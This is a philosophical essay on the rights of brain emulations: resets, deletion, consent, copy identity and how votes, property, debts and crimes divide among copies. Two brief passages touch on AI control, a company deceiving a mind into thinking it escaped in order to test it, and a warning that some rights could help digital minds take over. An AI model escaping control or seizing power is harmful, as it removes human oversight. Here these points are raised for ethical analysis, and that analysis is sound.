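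Relationship-based theories derive duties from ties between particular people, such as parents and children or friends. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that humans would probably owe more to human-grade AIs than to human strangers, since whoever creates a mind is responsible for its existence. They compare someone who controls a simulated world to a god, with a god's obligations to its inhabitants. The comparison applies better to an emulation's circumstances than to her character, which comes mostly from her biological original. A firm that starts her up would still owe her more than it owes an outside contractor, because she depends on it for everything. But this approach makes her protection depend partly on ties that the firm can control. If the firm resets her to the same saved copy every evening, she can't keep any new friends who might object to how it treats her.

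### The paused worker

A pause overnight is the least controversial part of the firm's plan. If Nadia agreed to it and woke up exactly as she was before it, it would be much like dreamless sleep, and followers of all four theories could accept it. They differ when she has not agreed. A utilitarian would ask what she and others lose because of the pause, perhaps an evening with her husband. A Kantian would object even if they lost nothing, as most people would if an employer sedated its staff at the end of each shift. Contractarians would probably allow pauses with notice and a guaranteed restart, because computer time is expensive. On a relationship-based view, it would matter a great deal that her husband and children were growing older without her.

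Restoring her to the morning's state is harder to defend. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the irreversible end of experience and identity, but that emulations with backups can have "partial deaths" that seem less bad. Losing one day this way is like the amnesia that some sedatives cause. But Nadia loses 200 days in a row. She never gets better at the job or tired of it, and if she decides to resign, the next reset erases her decision.

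Utilitarians would object least to a firm erasing an emulated worker's memory every day. A pleasant day is still pleasant if she later forgets it, and if she is happiest on her first day, repeating it may be good for her. They would count the learning and friendships she misses as losses, but the firm could try to compensate for them. A Kantian would object strongly, because the firm erases every conclusion she reaches about her own life. A contractarian should object too, because she cannot hold the firm to an agreement if she has forgotten how it behaved. Someone concerned with relationships would object that she cannot keep a friendship with a colleague who has to introduce himself again every day.

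*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving and reviving the dead, mentions a more permissive view that personal identity consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting branches of a person may sometimes be acceptable as long as the memories persist. This view might permit the firm to split Nadia in two for an afternoon and merge the two afterwards, if merging were possible. It does not support the nightly restore, which destroys the only record of her memories from that day.

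The theories disagree most clearly about deletion. A utilitarian who cares only about total happiness would see no loss if the firm replaced Nadia with an equally happy worker and nobody missed her or became afraid of the same fate. A utilitarian who counts the satisfaction of preferences would at least weigh her wish to go on living. Kantians would say that the firm destroys a person for its own convenience. Contractarians would compare what each side stands to lose, and the firm would lose very little by storing her file. On a relationship-based view, the firm is responsible for Nadia because it made her dependent on it, and deleting her would not release it from that responsibility.

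All four could therefore support storing Nadia instead of deleting her, at least while storage is cheap. But a stored mind that nobody ever runs again is hardly better off than a deleted one. Bradley and Saad ask what would stop the owner of such backups from eventually destroying them. A serious duty to store her would have to include a plan for restarting her, and someone other than the firm would have to be able to enforce it.

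### Interests peculiar to emulations

Most human rights rest on the assumption that a person has one body, which nobody else can copy or rewind. Sandberg (2014), quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), warns that anyone with access to an emulation's computer could erase or change her mental states, and that someone could illicitly copy her without her ever finding out. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg raised similar concerns about privacy, speed and surroundings. These concerns and Nadia's case suggest that an emulation has the following interests.

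- Deletion and pausing. An emulation has an interest in not being stopped without her consent, and in knowing when she will restart. A pause with no end date can be as bad for her as deletion.
- Copying. A thief who copies her has created someone with all her memories and secrets, whom he can then put to work. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. How the copies would divide her rights is a separate problem.
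- Editing. An edit can remove the very wish that would have led her to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state inspect the results and approve or veto them. This would be a good check on edits that someone else proposes. It would be a bad check on ordinary growth, because many people's younger selves would veto what they later became.
- Speed. Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that she can take part in non-digital society. Slowing her down does not reduce the experience she gets from a given computation. But at a hundredth of human speed, a year of her daughter's life would pass in less than four of her days. At a hundred times human speed, she would wait an hour and forty minutes for a friend to finish a one-minute answer.
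- Mental privacy. Kellmeyer, in *‘Neurorights’*, describes a debate about protecting the mental privacy and integrity of living people as brain-computer interfaces become better at inferring mental states. An emulation is much more exposed, because her operator already has a complete record of her mental state and lacks only the skill to interpret it.
- A tolerable environment. Sandberg suggested that existing virtual worlds might turn out to be too boring to live in.

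Some of these interests conflict. Someone has to inspect private computers to find out whether their owners are mistreating emulations, but an inspection can violate an emulation's privacy. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access that reports only whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the inspection. If the inspector were itself an emulation, it would be in something like Nadia's position, although it might have chosen the job freely and could keep the rest of its life.

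An emulation's need for company causes another conflict. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, doubt that most human minds could be happy for long without other minds around. But simulated neighbours added to a virtual world by its operator may themselves be able to suffer. Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest giving the uploaded person an extra sense that detects computational signs of suffering in the characters she deals with. Nobody knows what those signs would be, and the sense would not help characters who suffered when she wasn't there. It would be simpler to let emulations spend time with one another and with humans.

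Someone would also have to enforce these rights. Sandberg suggests that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing such laws would be as imperfect as the people who built the emulations. He cites several studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's well-being. He proposes relying on competition instead. Emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies for protection, or choose which country to belong to, so that protecting them became profitable.

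Competition might work well for an emulated lawyer with savings and a good reputation, but it would do nothing for Nadia, who earns no wages and cannot remember yesterday. Even if she hired an agency, the firm could restore an earlier version of her that had never heard of the agency. She needs protection against forced restoration before she can use any market. Chomanski doubts that competition would work for emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. Emulations in Nadia's position would need a similar arrangement.

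*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people negative rights, which require others not to interfere, and counts the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans among them. But it warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, and recommends research into which ones would be desirable before anyone grants them. This risk is a reason to treat rights to vote or make unlimited copies of oneself differently from rights not to be tortured or deleted, because it is hard to see how the latter would help anyone seize power.

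### Bradley and Saad's ten challenges

Bradley and Saad arrive at many of the same rights without choosing an ethical theory. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts out as an incoherent average of their minds. Over the equivalent of millions of years of biological processing, the company adjusts her until she can think clearly, then tests and alters her so that her goals reliably match human values. It lets her believe she has escaped and watches what she does. When it dislikes her choices, it erases her memory and changes her again. It also resets her to her most productive states, and finds that for much office work she does best when she thinks she has just returned from a nice vacation.

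Emma has no single biological original, so she is not strictly an emulation. A faithful emulation would begin with an adult's personality and values, so her makers would not need to build a mind from scratch, but they might still want to test and control her. Nine of the ten wrongs Bradley and Saad describe could easily happen to such an emulation, and each rests on a judgement that most people already make about humans.

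| Possible wrong | Judgement about humans behind it |
|---|---|
| Destruction | Killing someone seriously wrongs her, barring special circumstances such as self-defence |
| Suffering | Pain needs a justification such as medical treatment or preventing greater harm |
| Deception | Even a lie about military service, told for gain, is wrong |
| Brainwashing | Nobody should bypass a person's reasoning to install convenient beliefs |
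| Surveillance | A state that secretly monitored its citizens' thoughts would wrong them |
| Exploitation | Workers are owed fair pay and a free choice |
| Confinement | Locking up an innocent person wrongs her, even in a comfortable prison |
| Stunting | Nobody should impair a person's abilities for reasons that don't benefit her |
| Disenfranchisement | People should have a say in the arrangements that govern them |

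The tenth possible wrong is creating her at all. Bradley and Saad object that Emma's makers create her for their own purposes while foreseeing great harm to her. They do not object to having children in general. The charge is weaker if an emulation continues the life of someone who wanted to be emulated, and much stronger if a company scans someone to obtain a cheap worker. Bradley and Saad also raise the challenge of showing that they have missed no other serious wrongs, including harms that humans cannot imagine. This worry applies less to an emulation whose mind closely resembles a human's.

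Because the argument starts from ordinary judgements, someone who is unsure about Kant or utilitarianism can still accept it. But people formed those judgements in a world where minds can't be backed up, and some are less firm than they look. Most people accept quarantining an innocent person who has a dangerous infection, so confinement can be justified when the danger is great enough. Bradley and Saad could fairly reply that quarantine is usually short and that nobody infected the patient on purpose, whereas Emma's makers created the danger they want to contain.

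They also consider the excuse that a less ethical competitor would otherwise build such minds first. They point out that if every company reasons this way, the companies create the race each of them fears. They allow that there may be an ethical way to build such minds, but argue that anyone who treats a mind this way has a great deal to justify. Their argument succeeds, and for a faithful emulation the obvious justification to look for is her consent.

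### Consent to work

Bostrom and Shulman say that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. An emulation of an adult can plainly give it. Her employer might say that she already consented, because her biological original signed a contract before the scan.

Whether that contract binds her depends partly on personal identity. If she is the same person who signed, she made the promise herself, and people already bind their later selves when they take out mortgages or join the army. If she is a new person, her original had no more right to promise her labour than to promise a neighbour's. When the original survives the scan, the contract looks bad on either view, because the original keeps the fee while the emulation does the work. Sandberg notes that contract law would need updating to decide whether an agreement still applies to both the original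 and the copy when one party has been copied.

Even if the emulation is the same person as the original, the original cannot sign away more than anyone can sign away for herself. Many courts will make an employee who quits pay damages but will not force her to keep working, and no decent legal system enforces a contract to become a slave. The original also signed without knowing what being an emulation is like. At most, her signature supports a starting arrangement that the emulation can reject once she is running. For that, she needs somewhere else to run, since otherwise she must choose between the job and being switched off.

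The original can much more easily make promises that benefit the emulation. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure. The same contract would make sense even if identity were not preserved, because parents make arrangements for children who do not exist yet. If a host accepts money to keep an emulation running, the emulation can hold the host to that promise without having signed anything. The original's consent to the scan is still necessary, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that governments could ban attempts to simulate living people without their consent. But the original's consent only authorises someone to make the emulation. It does not settle what they may do to her afterwards.

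*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) calls for a thorough process to choose the first people to emulate. Employers would have their own preferences. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult's. They are particularly concerned about cases where someone has engineered the consent, or where an unusually compliant individual can copy itself to meet market demand, creating an enormous exploited underclass.

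Suppose a firm offers Nadia's job, including the nightly restore and the final deletion, to a thousand emulated accountants, and all but one refuse. If the firm needed a thousand human accountants, it would have to improve the terms until enough people accepted, which would help even the one person willing to take anything. With emulations, the firm can hire the one who accepted and run a thousand copies of her. Copying therefore leaves the other 999 with no bargaining power, and competition may push them to accept the same terms.

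Every copy in this example may sincerely agree to do the job. Among humans, widespread consent is some evidence that a job is worth doing, because many people with different needs have accepted it. But a thousand copies of one person provide no more evidence than she did alone, and the firm picked her because she was unusual. She might love preparing tax returns, or she might think so little of herself that she accepts whatever anyone asks of her. A utilitarian could welcome a thousand of her if her life is good, but her agreement does not make a bad life better. Bostrom and Shulman therefore also want people to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created. In practice, that means setting minimum conditions that no emulation can waive.

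A respondent to the biostasis survey pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. Her enthusiasm would suggest the scan was accurate, but it would be poor evidence that her life afterward was good, since she would say the same thing on her first morning whether the next 200 days were delightful or awful. Nadia's employer hears that first-morning answer every day. The employer could also try many starting moods and keep the one in which she agrees most readily.

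Bradley and Saad raise several objections to relying on an emulation's engineered consent. She cannot have consented in advance to the process that produced her consent. If that process involves deceiving her, her consent is not informed. Even without deception, the standard for consent should be higher when the treatment mainly benefits others, as it is for someone who offers a kidney to a stranger. And if her mind keeps changing, her agreement at one moment does not show that she still agrees later.

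The same problem is more serious when an emulation volunteers for dangerous research. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may agree to a very painful or even lethal experiment if researchers will delete the suffering copy and replace it with a backup. The restored backup would remember agreeing but not the pain. The copy in the experiment would also remember agreeing, but it may want to stop halfway, and its wishes should count while it exists. It would therefore be wrong to run an experiment that this copy cannot leave, even if the backup had volunteered.

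For ordinary work, asking Nadia on the last evening of the project is a better test than asking her on the first morning. The firm could let one copy of her keep her memories throughout, free to leave and without fear of deletion, and then ask whether she would agree to go through it again.

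## When a mind is copied, who holds its rights and property?

If Nadia's firm starts a second copy of her and lets both keep their memories, two accountants will remember the same childhood, wedding and bank password. The bank will need to know which of them may withdraw money from the account, and her husband will need to know which of them he is married to. The answers depend partly on whether a copy is the same person as the one it came from, and partly on which rules would still work once copying is cheap.

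### Is a copy the same person?

Theories of personal identity try to explain what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person survives only if her brain or living body does, so if technicians slice and scan her brain, she dies, and her emulation is a new person who remembers her life. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would be a poor substitute for his own. So even if emulations are conscious, it does not follow that anyone survives as one.

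According to psychological theories, a person survives if her memories, character and plans continue in the right way, with later mental states arising from earlier ones. The imaginary twin is not a serious problem for this view, because his memories did not come from Chalmers's life, whereas an emulation's memories come from the original's life. If the original is dead and only one emulation exists, a psychological theorist who thinks emulations are conscious will probably say that the original has survived.

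The difficulties start when two candidates could be the original person. Chalmers imagines that someone scans Dave without harming him, so BioDave is still alive when DigiDave wakes up in a computer. If both were Dave, they would have to be the same person as each other, yet they are in different places and can lead separate lives. Closest-continuer theories avoid the contradiction by counting only the best candidate as Dave. BioDave is Dave, but DigiDave would have been Dave if the scan had killed BioDave. Whether DigiDave is Dave therefore depends on what happens to someone else. If the scan destroys the brain and a technician starts two equally good emulations, neither is the closest, so Dave has apparently died, even though he would have survived if the technician had started only one.

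Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* strongly influenced this debate, rejected that kind of conclusion. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies, with each half carrying on the patient's whole psychology. Parfit concluded that the patient would be neither of the resulting people. But he thought division would be about as good for the patient as ordinary survival, because the patient's relation to each of them contains what fundamentally matters in survival, which for Parfit is not identity. *Replication Ethics* quotes his remark that "Two does not equal zero". A closely related branching view still uses the word "survive" and says that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, who are different people from each other. Chalmers considers this the best reply for someone who hopes to survive uploading.

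| Account | One emulation, original dead | One emulation beside the living original | Several copies, original dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | A new person | A new person | All new people |
| Psychological, with a closest continuer | The original | A new person, because the living human is closer | A tie, so perhaps none is the original |
| Branching | The original survives | The original survives as both | The original survives as all of them |
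| Parfit | About as good as survival | About as good as survival, though the emulation is not the original | About as good as survival, though none is the original |

Philosophers disagree widely about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological one, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact. The survey included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and rebuilds her from new matter, but none about emulation. In the teletransporter case, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Supporters of a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

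Chalmers also adapts his replacement argument to whether a person survives uploading. Suppose surgeons swap 1% of Dave's brain for equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so the wholly artificial Dave at the end should still be Dave. The surgeons could then do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds, and finally all at once, which amounts to an ordinary destructive upload. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are what preserve Dave's identity. The Ship of Theseus might likewise survive gradual repair, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. If that reply is right, one emulation could be the original person while another with identical code is not, and a court could not tell which was which by examining them.

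Science might one day provide better evidence. *Replication Ethics*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, compares identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people could reasonably have thought that a man was a child's father if he and the mother both accepted him in that role, and that there was nothing more to discover. DNA then revealed genetic parentage, which many families and courts care about. Kent thinks a future theory of consciousness might similarly give people a reason to say that someone can have only one true successor. But DNA did not make the man who raised the child irrelevant, and people would probably still argue about who should get the original person's property after a discovery about identity.

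Whether a copy counts as a new person or as the same person as her original, she doesn't get everything she might want. If she is a new person, she has as good a claim to a vote as any other new adult, but no automatic claim to her original's savings. If she is the same person, she has a claim to the savings but also owes the debts, and she already has a vote, which the other copies want to use too.

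### Do identical copies count separately?

A rule for dividing rights also has to account for how much copies matter. If a hundred copies lead different lives, it would be strange to deny that there are a hundred people to care about. The question is harder if a hundred emulations have exactly the same thoughts at the same moments. Bostrom and Shulman claim that two runs contain twice as much experience as one, even when the runs are identical.

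Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, had already defended a version of that claim, which he calls Duplication. He calls the opposing view, that two identical brains share a single stream of experience, Unification. On Unification, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is nothing wrong with making the copy as far as suffering is concerned. Bostrom finds that implausible, and says the view is even less plausible if the universe is infinite. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so no torturer on Earth would add any pain to the universe, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. Your own brain could even stop producing experience because it had entered a state that already existed elsewhere.

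The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit supporter of Unification that Bostrom could find. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. No single step seems to make you switch places, but by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that one person occupied both bodies all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two streams of experience throughout, however we decide which person is where. This seems right, since a puzzle about where someone ends up does not show how many experiences there are.

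Kent raises a different doubt, that nobody can say precisely how many runs there are. One computer could count as several if you imagine dividing each of its wires down the middle. Bostrom had already considered this case. He argues that inserting insulation along the dividing line would turn the machine into two computers, because each half could then respond to different inputs, but that merely imagining the line changes nothing. He accepts that a leaky insulator could produce a fractional number of experiences. This result is odd, but it at least answers the objection that there is nothing to count.

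Kent's own thought experiment is about the value of a life and leaves open how many experiences there are. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and dying, with ruined bodies but healthy brains. Technicians can scan them in time and run the rest of their lives inside sealed computers that nobody will ever observe. They can either run N different people once each or run Alice N times, through the same life with the same chance events. Running Alice N times is cheaper because it needs only one scan. If every run of a good life adds the same value, the technicians should run Alice N times.

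Kent describes two ways to reject the idea that rerunning a life is as good as creating a different one. Replication futility holds that repeating Alice's life adds nothing. Replication inferiority, the weaker view, holds that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, he says, he would feel at best muted gratitude on hearing that the same year would be run many times. It also seems unfair to give Alice every run when Bob could have had one.

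An online forum discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests a similar intuition with a hundred identical simulations. Under option A, exactly one simulation continues. Under option B, there is a 1% chance that they all continue and a 99% chance that they all stop. Either way, each simulation has a 1% chance of continuing and the expected number of survivors is one, so someone who simply adds up experience should not prefer either option. Some participants preferred A, which suggests that they valued the first surviving stream of experience more than the other 99, though they may also have disliked the risk of leaving nobody to finish what they had started.

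The cases about pain and the cases about good lives support different conclusions, but both intuitions can be accepted. A universe of identical Alices lacks variety, and variety may be valuable in addition to each person's welfare. Kent's objection about fairness concerns Bob's loss and does not show that any of the Alices matters less. But if futility applied to pain, an operator who had tortured one emulation could torture an exact copy without doing further harm. It is more plausible that each copy's pain counts in full and that a planner choosing whom to create has an extra reason to create different people.

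Kent also notes that it is hard to limit any discount to identical lives. If a second identical life adds little value, so does a second life in which one pixel of the visual field is briefly the wrong shade, because such a tiny difference can't create a whole life's worth of value. The discount therefore has to cover similar lives too, and someone has to define "similar". He warns against applying a measure of similarity to living humans, because it could easily become a coded way to dehumanise a group somebody dislikes. He thinks any sensible measure would probably treat every pair of existing humans as infinitely far apart.

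For most practical purposes, the discount would hardly matter. Kent's Alices stay identical only because they live in sealed computers with the same inputs. Copies who take different jobs begin to differ within moments and soon have different friends and worries.

### Three ways to divide a vote and a fortune

Giving every copy the full rights of a person is the simplest rule, and it follows naturally if each copy matters as much as anyone else. But a wealthy emulation could then pay to make many copies of itself, each with a vote.

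In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes allocating rights and moral worth by biological original rather than by copy. An emulation inherits the original's vote, human rights and unit of moral worth. Any further copies share that single allotment, as does the original if still alive. Dearnaley thinks emulations need human rights because they would resent slavery as much as anyone. He also thinks this way of counting is the only one that fits the human sense of fairness. He leaves open how to split the allotment.

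Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that whoever makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. They argue that if humans could spawn exact duplicates of themselves, countries would surely change their constitutions to stop people winning elections by cloning. If such a rule would be acceptable for humans, it may be acceptable for digital minds. They offer this as one possible adjustment and apply it only to votes.

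Suppose Omar, an emulated architect with one vote and $1 million, makes 99 copies of himself. The table assumes equal division under both sharing rules. It also applies these rules to money, although neither Dearnaley nor Shulman and Bostrom do so.

| Rule | Vote for each copy | Votes held by all 100 | Money for each copy | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy is a full person | 1 | 100 | $0, while Omar keeps $1 million | Make copies before an election |
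| One share per biological original | 1/100 | 1 | $10,000 | Make copies faster than your fellow copies do |
| The maker shares what he has | 1/100 | 1 | $10,000 | Make copies only if they are worth what they cost you |

Under the full-person rule, Omar could go from controlling one vote to controlling a hundred overnight by making 99 copies of himself, since the copies share his politics. He would pay only for the computers. The copies are new people with no claim on his savings, so someone else would have to support them. Lawmakers could make Omar cover that support without changing voting rights. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to cover their offspring's needs. At $2,000 a copy, Omar would have to set aside $198,000.

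The two sharing rules in the table give the same result until one of the copies makes more copies. Suppose the 37th Omar, who holds $10,000, makes 100 copies of himself. If all descendants of the original share equally, there are now 200 of them with $5,000 each. The 37th Omar and his copies together hold $505,000, of which $495,000 came from the other 99 Omars, and they control just over half of the family's vote. Every Omar can foresee this, so each has a reason to copy himself before the others do. If the maker instead shares only what he has, the 37th Omar and his copies get about $99 and 1/10,100 of a vote each, and the other 99 lose nothing.

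If a thief copies Nadia and starts the copy on his own machine, she loses half her vote under a rule that shares votes by biological original, even though she may never learn that the copy exists. Under sharing by maker, the thief loses half of his vote instead. Sharing by maker works less well against a company, which has no vote to share, so a country would need bonds or permits to stop firms from mass-producing supporters.

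The maker's rule is the best of the three for money and votes just after copying. It lets people copy themselves when they have a good reason, and puts the burden on the person who decides to do it. All hundred Omars also remember deciding to make the copies, so at least at first, none of them can complain that a stranger imposed the arrangement on him.

### Fifty years apart

At a hundred times human speed, the hundred Omars could each live 50 subjective years beyond their common past in six months. One might become a priest, another might remarry twice, and a third might regret going into architecture. If each still had a hundredth of a vote, they would be sharing one vote despite having less in common than many pairs of identical twins, who each have their own.

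Seth Herd raises a similar objection in *After Alignment*, a published dialogue with Dearnaley. He says that two uploads who have lived a thousand years since the split are clearly no longer the same person. Dearnaley agrees that this is a problem and calls his rule a partial solution, but adds that the rule is meant to discourage copying and that anyone who dislikes splitting a vote should not copy themselves.

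The reply is a weak defence of permanent sharing. It holds for Omar on the day he makes the copies, and perhaps for the copies too, since they remember making the choice, but it does not hold for someone copied by a thief. It also does not justify denying a man nearly all of his political rights for fifty years because of one decision. Parents also choose to have children who will become voters, and no democracy makes them share a single vote with those children once they are adults.

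Herd has reason to be cautious about eventually giving every copy a vote, though, because whichever group makes copies fastest would eventually control the government. Dearnaley answers that children often disagree with their parents, but admits that makers of digital minds could probably ensure that those minds agree with them. A waiting period would reduce the problem. Copies could begin with a share of their maker's vote and gain a full vote after eighteen years, the same wait children have. These would have to be calendar years, because otherwise Omar could run his supporters at high speed and have them ready to vote in about nine weeks. Waiting would only slow the growth in voters, so a country might still have to limit how many copies anyone makes.

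Most other rights should not depend on waiting. Dearnaley's allotment includes human rights and moral worth, but it is hard to see what a hundredth of a right against torture would be. If this means that torturing one of a hundred Omars is a hundredth as bad as torturing a man who never copied himself, the rule is wrong from the first day, before the copies' lives have diverged much. It also violates Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle that a being's origin does not in itself affect its status.

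Bostrom and Shulman show how to separate the two kinds of right. They think a law could have overriding practical reasons to treat beings of equal moral status differently, such as by limiting the political power of copies that somebody mass-produced illegally. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects to their whole list, arguing that they are adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic categories no longer fit. This objection is fair for equal votes, which only make sense if nobody can manufacture voters, but it is much less persuasive for torture, because a person's pain is no smaller when 99 copies of him exist.

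Giving each copy a hundredth of a person's rights is therefore not defensible after 50 years, and it was never defensible for rights other than the vote. Property is easier to handle because Omar can divide his money once, on the day of the copying, and each copy then keeps what he earns.

### Debts, promises and marriage

Suppose Omar also owed a bank $200,000 when he made the copies. If each of the hundred owed the full amount separately, the bank could collect $20 million on one loan. If only the first Omar owed it, he could hand his savings to the others and go bankrupt. Many legal systems have a sensible rule for people who borrow together. The lender can pursue any of them for the full debt but collect it only once, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares, which here would be $2,000 each. A loan that one copy takes out after the split should be his alone, because the other 99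 had no say in it.

Whether a contract that Omar signed before the copying binds all hundred of them probably depends on what it requires. If Omar promised to design a library, the client should get one library, and any of the copies could design it. If he promised to keep the client's plans secret, all hundred have to keep quiet, since they all know the plans. Benefits should not multiply with the copies. If a virtual concert hall sold Omar a lifetime ticket, it should not owe them a hundred tickets.

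Some of what Omar owns is hard to divide among his copies because it is part of him. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might share rights in intellectual property or reputation, much as a person today shares both with her self of a year ago. A group of copies might earn their whole living from knowledge they all have. If one Omar sold his stored state to a building firm, the firm could run as many copies of the architect as it liked, and the other 99 Omars would have to compete with them. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict such sales to preserve the incentive to develop valuable minds.

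Marriage can't work like a loan. Omar's wife agreed to marry one man, and a hundred men now remember the wedding. For cases where the original is still alive, Chalmers describes a natural answer, which is that BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions because he is Dave. It would be reasonable to let the original keep the marriage as well. If the original is no longer alive, then on a branching view the hundred Omars have equally good claims, and the law should not choose a husband for Omar's wife. She could stay married to one who also wants to continue, or to none. The others would lose her without having done anything wrong, which is a good reason for married people to discuss copying beforehand.

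### Crimes and backups

Suppose Omar robbed a bank before he made the copies. Conscious Entities (2015) considers a similar case about a robot called Crimbot. If engineers move a guilty robot's program into a new body, it seems natural to punish the program and leave the old body alone. But they could load the same program into any number of bodies, and it is unclear whether all the resulting robots would deserve punishment for what only one did.

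If a robbery normally carries ten years in prison, sentencing all hundred Omars in full would mean a thousand years for one crime, while splitting the sentence would give each of them about five weeks. A commenter on a recent essay about backups preferred splitting, at least if the criminal divides his concern among his copies so that each gets only a little. That may work for a robbery, because the copies have to share the money as well as the sentence. It fails for a murder committed in revenge, because every copy gets the full satisfaction and serves only a hundredth of the sentence. Each copy also remembers committing the crime and has the character that led to it. If guilt attaches to psychology, as Crimbot's case suggests, a murderer should not get a shorter sentence by copying himself. A crime that one copy commits after the copying is simpler, since the others neither committed it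 nor remember it.

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) concerns conscious AI people with humanlike minds, but its cases apply equally well to emulations. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later technicians restore her from a backup made in March. The new Shriya gets her possessions back, because losing five months is not enough of a death for anyone else to inherit them. It is less clear whether she must give the lectures in China that the old Shriya promised in July. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it restores her as a child.

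If the old Shriya committed a crime in July, the new one has a good defence. If technicians had started the March backup immediately in a second body, she would have been a separate person by July, and nobody would blame her for the other Shriya's crime. The only difference is that they started it later. The commenter who wanted to split sentences objects that people could then commit crimes and escape punishment by restoring themselves. But if the old Shriya planned the crime before making the backup, a court could convict the restored Shriya of her part in the plan. If the plan came later, the restored Shriya should not go to prison for the crime. She should still return anything the old Shriya stole and compensate the victims, because she has taken over the old Shriya's property and should take over the claims against it too.

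Sandberg asked in Live Science whether inactive backups should get a share of the original's property. They should not, because a stored file can't spend anything. If each backup got an equal share, an emulation who backed herself up every night would own less than 1% of her money after 100 nights. A backup still needs legal protection for the sake of the person it could restore. Schwitzgebel imagines Dr. Evil deleting Shriya's backup without her noticing. Even if she never needs it, he has wronged her by putting her at risk, though it is hard to say how serious the wrong is.

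A person could be restored by mistake while still alive. Suppose Shriya loses contact on an expedition, her family has her restored, and she returns six months later to find another Shriya living in her house. On a closest-continuer theory, the restored woman was never Shriya. On a branching view, both have continued the same life. Under either theory, it would be unfair to evict the restored Shriya with nowhere to go, because she didn't ask anyone to start her and may have spent those months working on the house. The traveller should get her house back, and whoever ordered the restoration without checking should pay for the restored Shriya's housing.

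## What is owed to simulations of the dead, and to the dead themselves?

Most people die without leaving a backup like Shriya's, though a few leave a preserved brain and many leave letters, photographs and recordings. Ruth is a hypothetical piano teacher who died at 71, leaving decades of diaries and 300 hours of video. If technicians had preserved her brain, someone might one day emulate it. If not, a very advanced AI might reconstruct something like her mind from the diaries and videos. Today's chatbots can only imitate the way she talked. Her family might describe any of these as bringing Ruth back, but they differ in whether the result is conscious, whether it is Ruth, and whom its makers might wrong.

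### Preserved brains

An emulation made from Ruth's preserved brain would have as good a claim to consciousness and moral status as any other faithful emulation. The years in storage make little difference. Chalmers thinks that if technicians reactivated the brain itself, it would be natural to say that Ruth had woken from a long coma. If they emulated it without reactivating it, whether she survived would depend on which theory of identity is correct, as it would for any other upload.

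He also imagines technicians making a series of emulations from one preserved brain as scanning improves, and finally reactivating the brain, which would require scans that leave it intact. Someone who thinks people survive uploading could say that Ruth's life had branched, while a pessimist would say that only the woman with the reactivated brain is Ruth. Either way, the technicians could easily mistreat the early emulations. The second might lack half of Ruth's memories, and they might see her as a draft to delete once the third was ready. But if she is conscious, she has her own interest in going on living, and that interest is no weaker because a later emulation remembers more.

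People who arrange to be preserved can leave instructions about what may be done with them later, and Chalmers points out that their views on uploading may affect what they should write. Ruth might have allowed reactivation but forbidden emulation, or asked technicians to wait for a scan good enough to recover nearly everything. Technicians who ignored her instructions would at least be betraying someone who had trusted them.

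### Reconstruction from records

Chalmers uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for building an upload from whatever records of a person exist, which might include medical data, genetic material, recordings, her writings and the testimony of people who knew her. These records would leave out most of her life, but he thinks a superintelligent AI might still reconstruct much of her mind from them, because the structure human brains share rules out many possibilities. He says only that it is "not out of the question" that, with detailed brain images and extensive video, the AI could in principle get close to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts affect one another as the parts of the original brain did.

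Chalmers asks whether an isomorph of Einstein, reconstructed from records, would be Einstein. On the pessimistic view, this would at best be like a copy of Einstein surviving, while on the optimistic view it would be like Einstein waking from a long coma. Chalmers does not choose between these views, but he thinks people will probably take the same attitude to reconstruction as they do to ordinary uploading.

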